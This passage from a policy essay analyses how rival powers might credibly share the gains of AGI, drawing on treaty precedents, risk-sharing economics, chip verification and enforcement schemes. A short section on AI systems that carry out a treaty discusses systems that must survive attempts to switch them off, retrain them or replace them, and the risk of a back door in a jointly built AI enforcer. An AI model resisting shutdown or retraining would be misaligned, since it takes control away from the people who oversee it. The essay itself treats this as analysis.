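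The draft treaty is also temporary. Members would have to negotiate permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. The second negotiation over Intelsat reduced American power, but a second one over AGI could increase it if the United States no longer needed its partners' money, chips or engineers.

### Dividing resources in advance

States could instead divide resources that nobody can use yet, such as those in space. Each would receive its own region, so nobody would have to calculate the profits of AGI. A region would be valuable only to a state that could reach and defend it, so each share would also need to include access to the technology to do so.

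If the resources are astronomically large, a tiny share might be enough. Bostrom calculates that someone who owned 1,000 galaxies could give every living person ten solar systems with 0.1% of them. But some people care about having more than others have, and Bostrom doubts that such a distant prospect would reassure governments in the years before superintelligence. Dividing space between the United States and China would also conflict with the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which prohibits states from claiming territory there.

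The closest precedent is the international regime for seabed mining. In 1970, the UN General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the "common heritage of mankind". In 1982, before anyone had begun commercial mining there, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea set out detailed terms for sharing it. A mining company could pay the new International Seabed Authority 5% of the value of its metals for the first ten years and 12% after that, or choose a lower charge plus a share of its profits. It would also pay at least $1 million a year and might have to sell its technology to the Authority's own mining enterprise.

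The convention set out a way to divide resources of uncertain value. A company had to propose an area large enough for two mines and split it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority then chose one part to reserve for its own enterprise or for developing countries. Since the company did not know which part it would keep, it had reason to divide the area evenly. The winner of an AGI race could divide resources the same way and let the loser choose, although the loser would need enough information to tell which part was better.

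The United States refused to sign, as did Britain and West Germany, and most other industrial states did not ratify. In 1994, shortly before the convention came into force, governments rewrote the mining terms to bring these states in. They abolished the fixed scale of payments, with new rates to be set later, and removed the limits on production and the duty to sell technology. Industrial states no longer had to finance the Authority's enterprise and gained more power on its council to block decisions. The governments kept the method of dividing sites. The United States still did not ratify, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining in international waters.

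Governments agreed on shares under the seabed regime before anyone knew what mining would yield, which is the timing that advocates of pooling recommend. But everyone already knew which states had the money and technology to mine, and those states expected to do better by staying out than by accepting the original terms. By 1994, falling metal prices and a wider shift towards free markets had also made those terms harder to defend. Signing an AGI agreement early would likewise not protect a share if one side were already the clear favourite and the terms ignored its advantage.

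### Whether leadership can be divided

Leadership is harder to divide than income, because two states with different aims cannot both have the final decision. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon allows that an indivisible issue could in principle cause a war, because there might be no compromise both sides preferred to fighting. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell argues that such a compromise always exists as long as fighting is destructive.

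Suppose states A and B want a territory that only one can own. If they fight, A wins with probability *p* and the war destroys a fraction *d* of the territory's value. Fighting is then worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. They could instead draw lots with the same odds, which would be worth *p* to A and 1 − *p* to B. Both prefer the draw because it destroys nothing.

Two evenly matched powers could draw lots for leadership in AGI instead of racing for it. If the winner could then develop AGI carefully enough to reduce the chance of ruin from 20% to 5%, each power's chance of leading would rise from 40% to 47.5%. Even powers that liked gambles too much to accept any division of the prize would prefer an agreed lottery to an evenly matched race with a higher chance of ruin.

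A lottery for leadership makes the race less wasteful but doesn't insure anyone, because the loser of the draw still gets no share of leadership. To provide insurance, the winner would have to compensate the loser from the rest of the prize. Suppose leadership is worth 20 units to either power and the rest of the prize is worth 80. The leader could keep 30 of the 80 and give the other 50 to its rival, which would leave both with 50. Compensation works only if money can make up for losing control, and a government that feared conquest might not accept any amount of money in place of its own means of defence.

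States can also divide leadership by sharing the power to block decisions. The kill switches and voting rules in Forethought's joint project would let several countries stop a dangerous use of AGI, although no country could order a new use alone. For a state that mainly fears domination, a veto may be worth more than a large income. But members who disagree may also block useful decisions, or give up on the project and start racing again.

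Powell compares an agreed lottery to binding arbitration, which spares both sides the expense of a trial but works only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards. A state that lost a draw for leadership could return to the race, and a state that won could stop paying compensation. On Powell's account, the obstacle is that neither state can commit to accepting the result, not that leadership cannot be divided.

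## Whether the winner would pay

Whatever form a share takes, nobody can force a winner with a decisive strategic advantage to hand it over. In the two-power model, a winner that honours an even split keeps 5,000 units, and one that defaults keeps 10,000. Governments often keep to treaties because breaking them would bring sanctions and a bad reputation, but Forethought accepts that such threats would not matter to a state that could take nearly everything. Both powers can foresee this when they negotiate, and if each is sure that the other would default, the promise is worth nothing to either.

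A winner whose advantage fell slightly short of decisive might pay to avoid retaliation. Suppose retaliation would leave it with a single unit. With logarithmic utility, it would rather pay half the prize than default if the risk of retaliation were above 7.5%. With square-root utility, the threshold is about 30%. If it owed only a tenth of the prize, risks of 1.1% and 5%, respectively, would be enough. But a state with a decisive advantage would run no such risk, so it would need some other reason to pay.

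### Insurance without courts

Villagers often insure one another even though no court would enforce the arrangement. *Reciprocity without Commitment* (Coate and Ravallion, 1993) explains how this can work between two self-interested households that know each other's circumstances. A household with a good harvest helps its neighbour because it expects to need help one day, and the neighbour will remember a refusal.

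Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, wrote out the condition for two parties who cannot bind themselves. Suppose that after any refusal, each household lives on its own harvest for good. If each year's luck is independent of the last, a household with a harvest of *y* will keep only *c* and hand over the rest if

*u*(*y*) − *u*(*c*) ≤ (β/(1 − β)) × (*U*ₚ − *U*ₐ)

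The left-hand side is the utility the household gives up this year, and the right-hand side is the value of future cover. *U*ₚ is the household's average yearly utility in the pool, *U*ₐ is its average yearly utility on its own, and β is the weight it gives to utility next year relative to the same utility now.

In a good year, the hillside household gives up 2.09 units of utility by splitting the harvest equally. In return, the pool raises the household's average utility by 0.41 a year. It will split equally if β, the value it places on next year's utility relative to this year's, is at least 0.84. If β is 0.8, it won't split equally, but it will still hand over up to 28 sacks instead of 37.5. If β is below two thirds, it will hand over nothing.

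This account seems to fit real villages fairly well. *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) compared its predictions with household records from three Indian villages. The account explained how consumption responded to changes in income much better than a theory in which villagers pool all their risks. It was worse at explaining differences between households, because the richer ones consumed less than it predicted.

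### When good luck lasts

Kocherlakota explains that a rich party shares in this setting because it is sure to be poor again one day. The winner of an AGI race might never be poor again. Ligon and colleagues allow luck to persist from year to year, and the farming example shows how much this matters. Suppose β is 0.9 and both households know how likely a lucky one is to be lucky again next year. If that chance is 50%, both households would keep to an equal split. Once it passes about 71%, the lucky household would refuse it. If its luck is certain to last, the lucky household expects 100 sacks every year on its own and 62.5 in the pool, so it would refuse to share anything.

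In a village, people who care more about the future are more reliable partners, and Kocherlakota (1996) showed in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* that sufficiently patient people end up sharing all their risk. But a permanent winner that cares more about the future has more to gain from keeping the whole prize. Its aversion to risk gives it no reason to pay either, because the risk it wanted to insure against has passed.

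The condition could still hold if the winner faced a remaining risk that its partners could help with, such as a later contest over resources in space. Penalties can also take the place of future cover as a reason to pay. Ligon and colleagues include the shame of breaking an agreement and a reprimand from the village council, and find that a large enough penalty makes full insurance possible. A winner's own courts, voters or officials might impose similar penalties, but a government with AGI might depend on them less than governments do now.

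### Large and rapid shifts in power

The same difficulty can end a bargain before anyone wins. Powell considers two parties who divide a stream of benefits with a total value of *B*. Each can secure a minimum by force, *M*₁ for the first and *M*₂ for the second, although fighting destroys part of the total. The first party is growing stronger, so its minimum will soon rise to *M*₁′. If δ is the weight that both give to the next period, the bargain breaks down when

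δ*M*₁′ − *M*₁ > *B* − (*M*₁ + *M*₂)

The left-hand side is the shift in power, and the right-hand side is the surplus from avoiding a fight. The rising party can offer its rival everything available now, but it cannot credibly promise to accept less later than it will be able to take. If the most it can credibly offer is too little, the rival does better to fight while it still can.

For example, suppose two patient states are evenly matched and a war would destroy 20% of what they are disputing. Each can secure 40% of the total by fighting now. If one state's chance of victory is about to rise to 75%, it will be able to secure 60%. That leaves its rival 40%, the same as the rival could secure by fighting now, so peace can just hold. If the chance is about to rise to 100%, the rising state will be able to secure 80%, and its rival can get at most 20% by waiting. The rival therefore attacks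 first, although both would have preferred a lasting even split. It would wait only if a war would destroy more than a third of the total.

The speed of the shift in power matters because a state that loses power slowly can receive compensation along the way. AGI might leave no time for this if a small lead became overwhelming within a few rounds of negotiation. Powell's condition still applies to a pool agreed beforehand, because the pool depends on the rising state's promise to pay, which is the kind of promise the condition rules out.

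### A pool that does pay

Some governments already belong to a pool that pays reliably. CCRIF (formerly the Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility) began in 2007, after Hurricane Ivan had devastated much of the region. According to *Natural Catastrophes Insurance Cover Individual System Summary Updates* (2026), it had 39 members in July: 19 Caribbean governments, four Central American governments, 15 electricity and water companies and a tourist attraction. Members paid about $62 million in premiums for the 2024–25 policy year. By July 2026 CCRIF had paid them $483 million in total, including $70.8 million to Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa, a record for a single policy. In October it was preparing to pay Panama another $17.4 million after an earthquake, according to *CCRIF to pay US $17.4m to Panama after M7.7 quake* (Evans, 2026).

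CCRIF's payouts leave little room for dispute because they don't depend on an assessment of the actual damage. A policy pays out when a computer model, using measurements such as wind speed, estimates losses above an agreed level. CCRIF's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) reports that payouts take no more than 14 days and that the facility's probability of default is below 0.1%.

The more important difference from an AGI pool is that CCRIF collects the money first. When a hurricane hits Jamaica, nobody has to persuade Barbados to pay, because the money comes from premiums, from reserves that stood at $141 million in May 2026, and from reinsurers, which are outside companies that insure the insurer. Reinsurance lets CCRIF promise far more than it holds. *CCRIF lifts parametric risk pool coverage another 14.5% to $1.8bn* (Willard, 2026) reports the total cover for the current policy year, $1.8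 billion, which would be many times the reserves if every policy paid out in full.

States in an AGI race could not set aside the prize in advance, because it does not exist yet. If both powers in Forethought's model put everything they own today into a common fund, it would hold 20 units, or 0.4% of the 5,000 that the winner would owe. The winner would rather forfeit its own deposit than pay a debt 500 times as large. Reinsurance would not help, since no outsider could cover such a sum. The fund would also need a custodian that the winner could not coerce.

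### How little countries insure one another

Countries share much less of their ordinary income risk than simple theory predicts. If they pooled it fully, each country's consumption would follow world output more closely than its own output, so consumption would be more closely correlated between countries than output is. In 1992, the economists David Backus, Patrick Kehoe and Finn Kydland reported the opposite in data from rich countries.

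Later studies measured how much of a fall in a region's output is kept from reducing its residents' consumption. Pierfederico Asdrubali, Bent Sørensen and Oved Yosha estimated in 1996 that American states smoothed about three quarters of such shocks through investments in other states, federal taxes and transfers, and borrowing. Sørensen and Yosha found in 1998 that rich countries smoothed only about 40% within a year, mainly through government deficits and company saving. Income earned across borders contributed almost nothing.

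American states share a national government and courts, which suggests that enforcement is part of the explanation. Reichlin's *Relating Output and Volatility in a Model of International Risk Sharing* shows in theory how countries that cannot commit to repaying each other may get only partial insurance. But investors also prefer companies in their own country, and many goods and services are hard to trade, so weak commitments are not the only cause of the gap. Recessions are also a poor guide to a race for AGI, because countries lose relatively little by going without insurance against a recession, whereas the size of the AGI prize would increase both the demand for insurance and the temptation to default.

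### How likely payment has to be

Forethought notes that a pool can be worth joining even if it might collapse, and its model shows how much risk the parties could accept. For two powers with even odds of winning and logarithmic utility, racing has an expected utility of 2 each, while a guaranteed half of the prize has a utility of 3.7. If a collapse simply put both powers back where they started, any chance of success would make the deal worth trying.

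Joining could weaken a state, however, if it slowed its own programme or opened its laboratories to inspectors. Suppose that joining halves its chance of winning if the deal collapses, from 50% to 25%. A collapse then leaves it with an expected utility of 1. If *h* is the probability that the deal holds, joining is worthwhile when

3.7*h* + 1 × (1 − *h*) ≥ 2

which gives a minimum of about 37%. The table shows the minimum for other cases.

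| What a state loses by joining if the deal collapses | Logarithmic utility | Square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any chance | Any chance |
| Half its chance of winning | 37% | 55% |
| Its whole chance of winning | 54% | 71% |

If joining halved its chance of winning, a risk-neutral power would want to be nearly certain that the deal would hold. Uneven odds also raise the probability required. A favourite with logarithmic utility and a 75% chance of winning would need at least a 68% probability that the deal would hold, if joining halved its chance of winning.

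The two powers cannot both lose half their chances in the same collapse unless an outsider wins, so these figures describe what each power fears for itself. A power that expected both sides to slow down equally would have little to fear from a collapse.

A winner might also default after the race has ended. Suppose one power would certainly pay if it won but doubts that its rival would. With logarithmic utility and even odds of winning, it would still prefer an even split to racing if it thought its rival was at least 8% likely to pay. With square-root utility, the threshold is 42%. The logarithmic figure, as before, isn't very reliable, but even with square-root utility the power wouldn't need to be close to certain that its rival would pay.

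### Preventing an outright victory

The most direct remedy is to stop either power from gaining a decisive advantage. Forethought suggests that the two could grow in proportion to each other and retaliate against small violations. As in the village, each would then still need the other's future cooperation. By the earlier calculation, a 30% chance of ruinous retaliation would be enough to deter a power with square-root utility from breaking an even split.

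Balanced growth requires that each side can observe the other's capabilities, that no single violation is decisive, and that both care enough about the future. American and Soviet arms control met these conditions well enough to limit nuclear arsenals, with satellites and later inspectors checking compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty even restricted defences, so that each side remained vulnerable to retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for AI in 2025, in which each power keeps the ability to disable the other's most dangerous projects. But the technology needed to break away might be easy to build in secret, because satellites can detect a missile silo but not a better training method.

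Staged agreements would put less at stake in any one default. The powers could divide the gains of the next few years, see whether both had paid, and then negotiate the next stage. But as with expiry dates, a power that had pulled ahead could dictate the next stage. A known final stage is also dangerous. Neither side would have future cover to lose by defaulting then, and both could foresee this at the stage before. The villagers avoid this problem because they need only believe that their arrangement will probably continue. An AGI agreement could leave out a final date, but the powers might still expect AGI to end the arrangement whenever it arrived.

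#### Verification of computing power

Both proposals depend on knowing what the other side is doing with its chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes fitting AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that can prove how their owner has used them. Its model counts the value of keeping an agreement as 1 and the value of losing a race as 0. If *W* is the value of winning, *r* the chance that a race ends in ruin and *w* the chance that the first state to cheat goes on to win, the agreement is stable when

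*W*(1 − *r*)*w* < 1

With *W* at 1.5 and *r* at 10%, cheating is worthwhile only if it brings at least a 74% chance of winning. With *W* at 2, the threshold drops to 56%. For an even split between powers with square-root utility, *W* is about 1.41, so the threshold is about 79%. If inspectors caught cheating quickly, a cheat would gain only a small head start, and its chance of winning, *w*, would stay close to one half.

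Rivals would first have to trust the device. One proposed design puts two processors on each chip, one made by each bloc, and locks the chip if their outputs disagree. Inspectors would also take random chips apart. If they inspected one chip in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of a thousand compromised chips. States would still need to find and register the powerful chips that lack these processors, and search for secret data centres.

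Verification alone doesn't stop a state from quitting the agreement. The state could stop reporting and immediately redirect its chips to forbidden work, and its rival would do the same. The chips could instead enforce the rules by blocking certain kinds of training unless enough governments approved a change. That would make the agreement harder to break, but a state that found a flaw in the enforcement mechanism could race ahead while its rival's chips were still locked. Neither approach transfers any of the prize from the winner to the loser. Verification can show a state that its rival is about to win, but the state still needs a way to act on that information.

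### Binding the winner in advance

States could place assets where a defaulting winner would lose them. Bostrom's equity model does this with data centres abroad and keys held by several countries, and the hardware proposal would let each bloc disable much of the other's computing power. Such assets resemble a bond that the winner forfeits by refusing to pay, so they deter default only if they are worth at least as much as the debt. If the prize were to be split evenly, the winner's partners would have to be able to seize or disable half of its resources.

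That proportion would be hard to maintain. If assets abroad made up half of a state's economy, and the economy doubled every year while those assets stayed the same, they would make up only a sixteenth after three years. A state with AGI might also rebuild them at home or seize them. Hosts could misuse their position too, for example by stealing model weights or threatening to cut off computing power unless they received a larger share. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes an example in which any two of three blocs could refuse to renew the chips' operating licences and make demands of the third.

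#### AI systems that carry out the treaty

Governments might instead give an AI system control over whether the winner pays, before they know who will win. Forethought describes two versions. The first would retaliate automatically against violations, even when retaliation no longer served the state that built the system. The Soviet Dead Hand system applied the same idea to nuclear war, but an AI system could respond to a small violation with a small penalty. The second version would bind the state that built it by having enough power to damage that state if it broke the treaty.

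A retaliation system works only if it can still hurt the winner after the winner has gained its advantage, but a winner that can still be hurt does not have a decisive advantage. A system inside the winner's own government avoids this difficulty but has to survive attempts to switch it off, retrain it or replace it. Rivals would also need to confirm that the system they had inspected was the one in charge. Forethought observes that this shifts the monitoring problem to the system itself without removing it. An AI system with the power to punish its own country would also be dangerous if it misread the treaty or the evidence.

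#### A jointly built enforcer

No court exists to enforce the deal, but the two powers could create an enforcer together. In Forethought's example, the United States and China build an impartial military force controlled by AI systems they have jointly designed for this purpose. States have never managed to create a world police force, partly because any force strong enough to do the job would be extremely valuable to capture. Forethought suggests that AI controllers could be harder to corrupt than human commanders and that both sides could check the AIs' motives.

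Such a force would have to stay stronger than either power as they grew, so it would need a guaranteed supply of chips, energy and weapons. It would itself have something close to a decisive strategic advantage, so the powers would have to trust its design more than they trusted each other. A hidden flaw or back door could give one of them that advantage. Building the force would also be dangerous, because a power that expected to lose its freedom of action once the force was complete might break away beforehand.

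#### Developing AGI together

If the two countries ran a single joint project, neither would win, so neither would owe the other a payment. Forethought cites a 2025 proposal by Goldstein and Salib for the major powers to develop frontier AI together. The powers could also merge other functions step by step, as members of the European Union did with trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, their currencies. One aim of European integration was to make countries so dependent on each other that war between them became unthinkable.

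Joint development also faces the verification problem, because it needs strong evidence that neither partner has a second project at home. A partner might also copy the model weights and leave. Running the AI only on secure hardware that requires both partners' approval could make this harder, but the departing partner's scientists would still take home what they had learned. Joint development is politically difficult too. Two governments that trusted each other enough to build AGI together might not have needed a pool, although a smaller exchange of technology or mutual vetoes could build that trust gradually.

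### Cause for hope, or for war

Forethought is cautiously optimistic about enforcement, partly because these methods can be combined. Balanced growth could allow time to test AI systems that carry out the treaty, and a partial merger could give each party more to lose by breaking away. Each method would only have to make payment more likely, since a pool can work even when payment is far from certain. Forethought also warns that leaders might reject the most promising methods as too strange or untested.

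The pessimistic view starts from the same facts. If a state expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage and does not believe any promise to share, it may attack while it still can, as in Powell's account of preventive war. A credible share could remove the reason to attack, but the state might need more confidence in the promise to hold back than it needed to sign. Suppose again that a war would destroy 20% of the prize, and that a state about to fall behind has an even chance of winning the war. If it expected half the prize from a winner that paid and nothing from one that defaulted, it would wait only if the chance of payment was at least 63% with square-root utility, or 80% if it was risk-neutral, so a state that signed at 55% might still attack later.

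How much a war would destroy matters as much as how credible the promise is. If war would destroy half of the prize, the square-root threshold drops to 50%, and a nuclear war could destroy much more than half. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three ways AGI might lead to preventive war and judges the probability low in absolute terms. It judges a state more likely to start such a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. On that view, war is more likely after somebody has won, when the pool's members would be waiting for the winner to pay.
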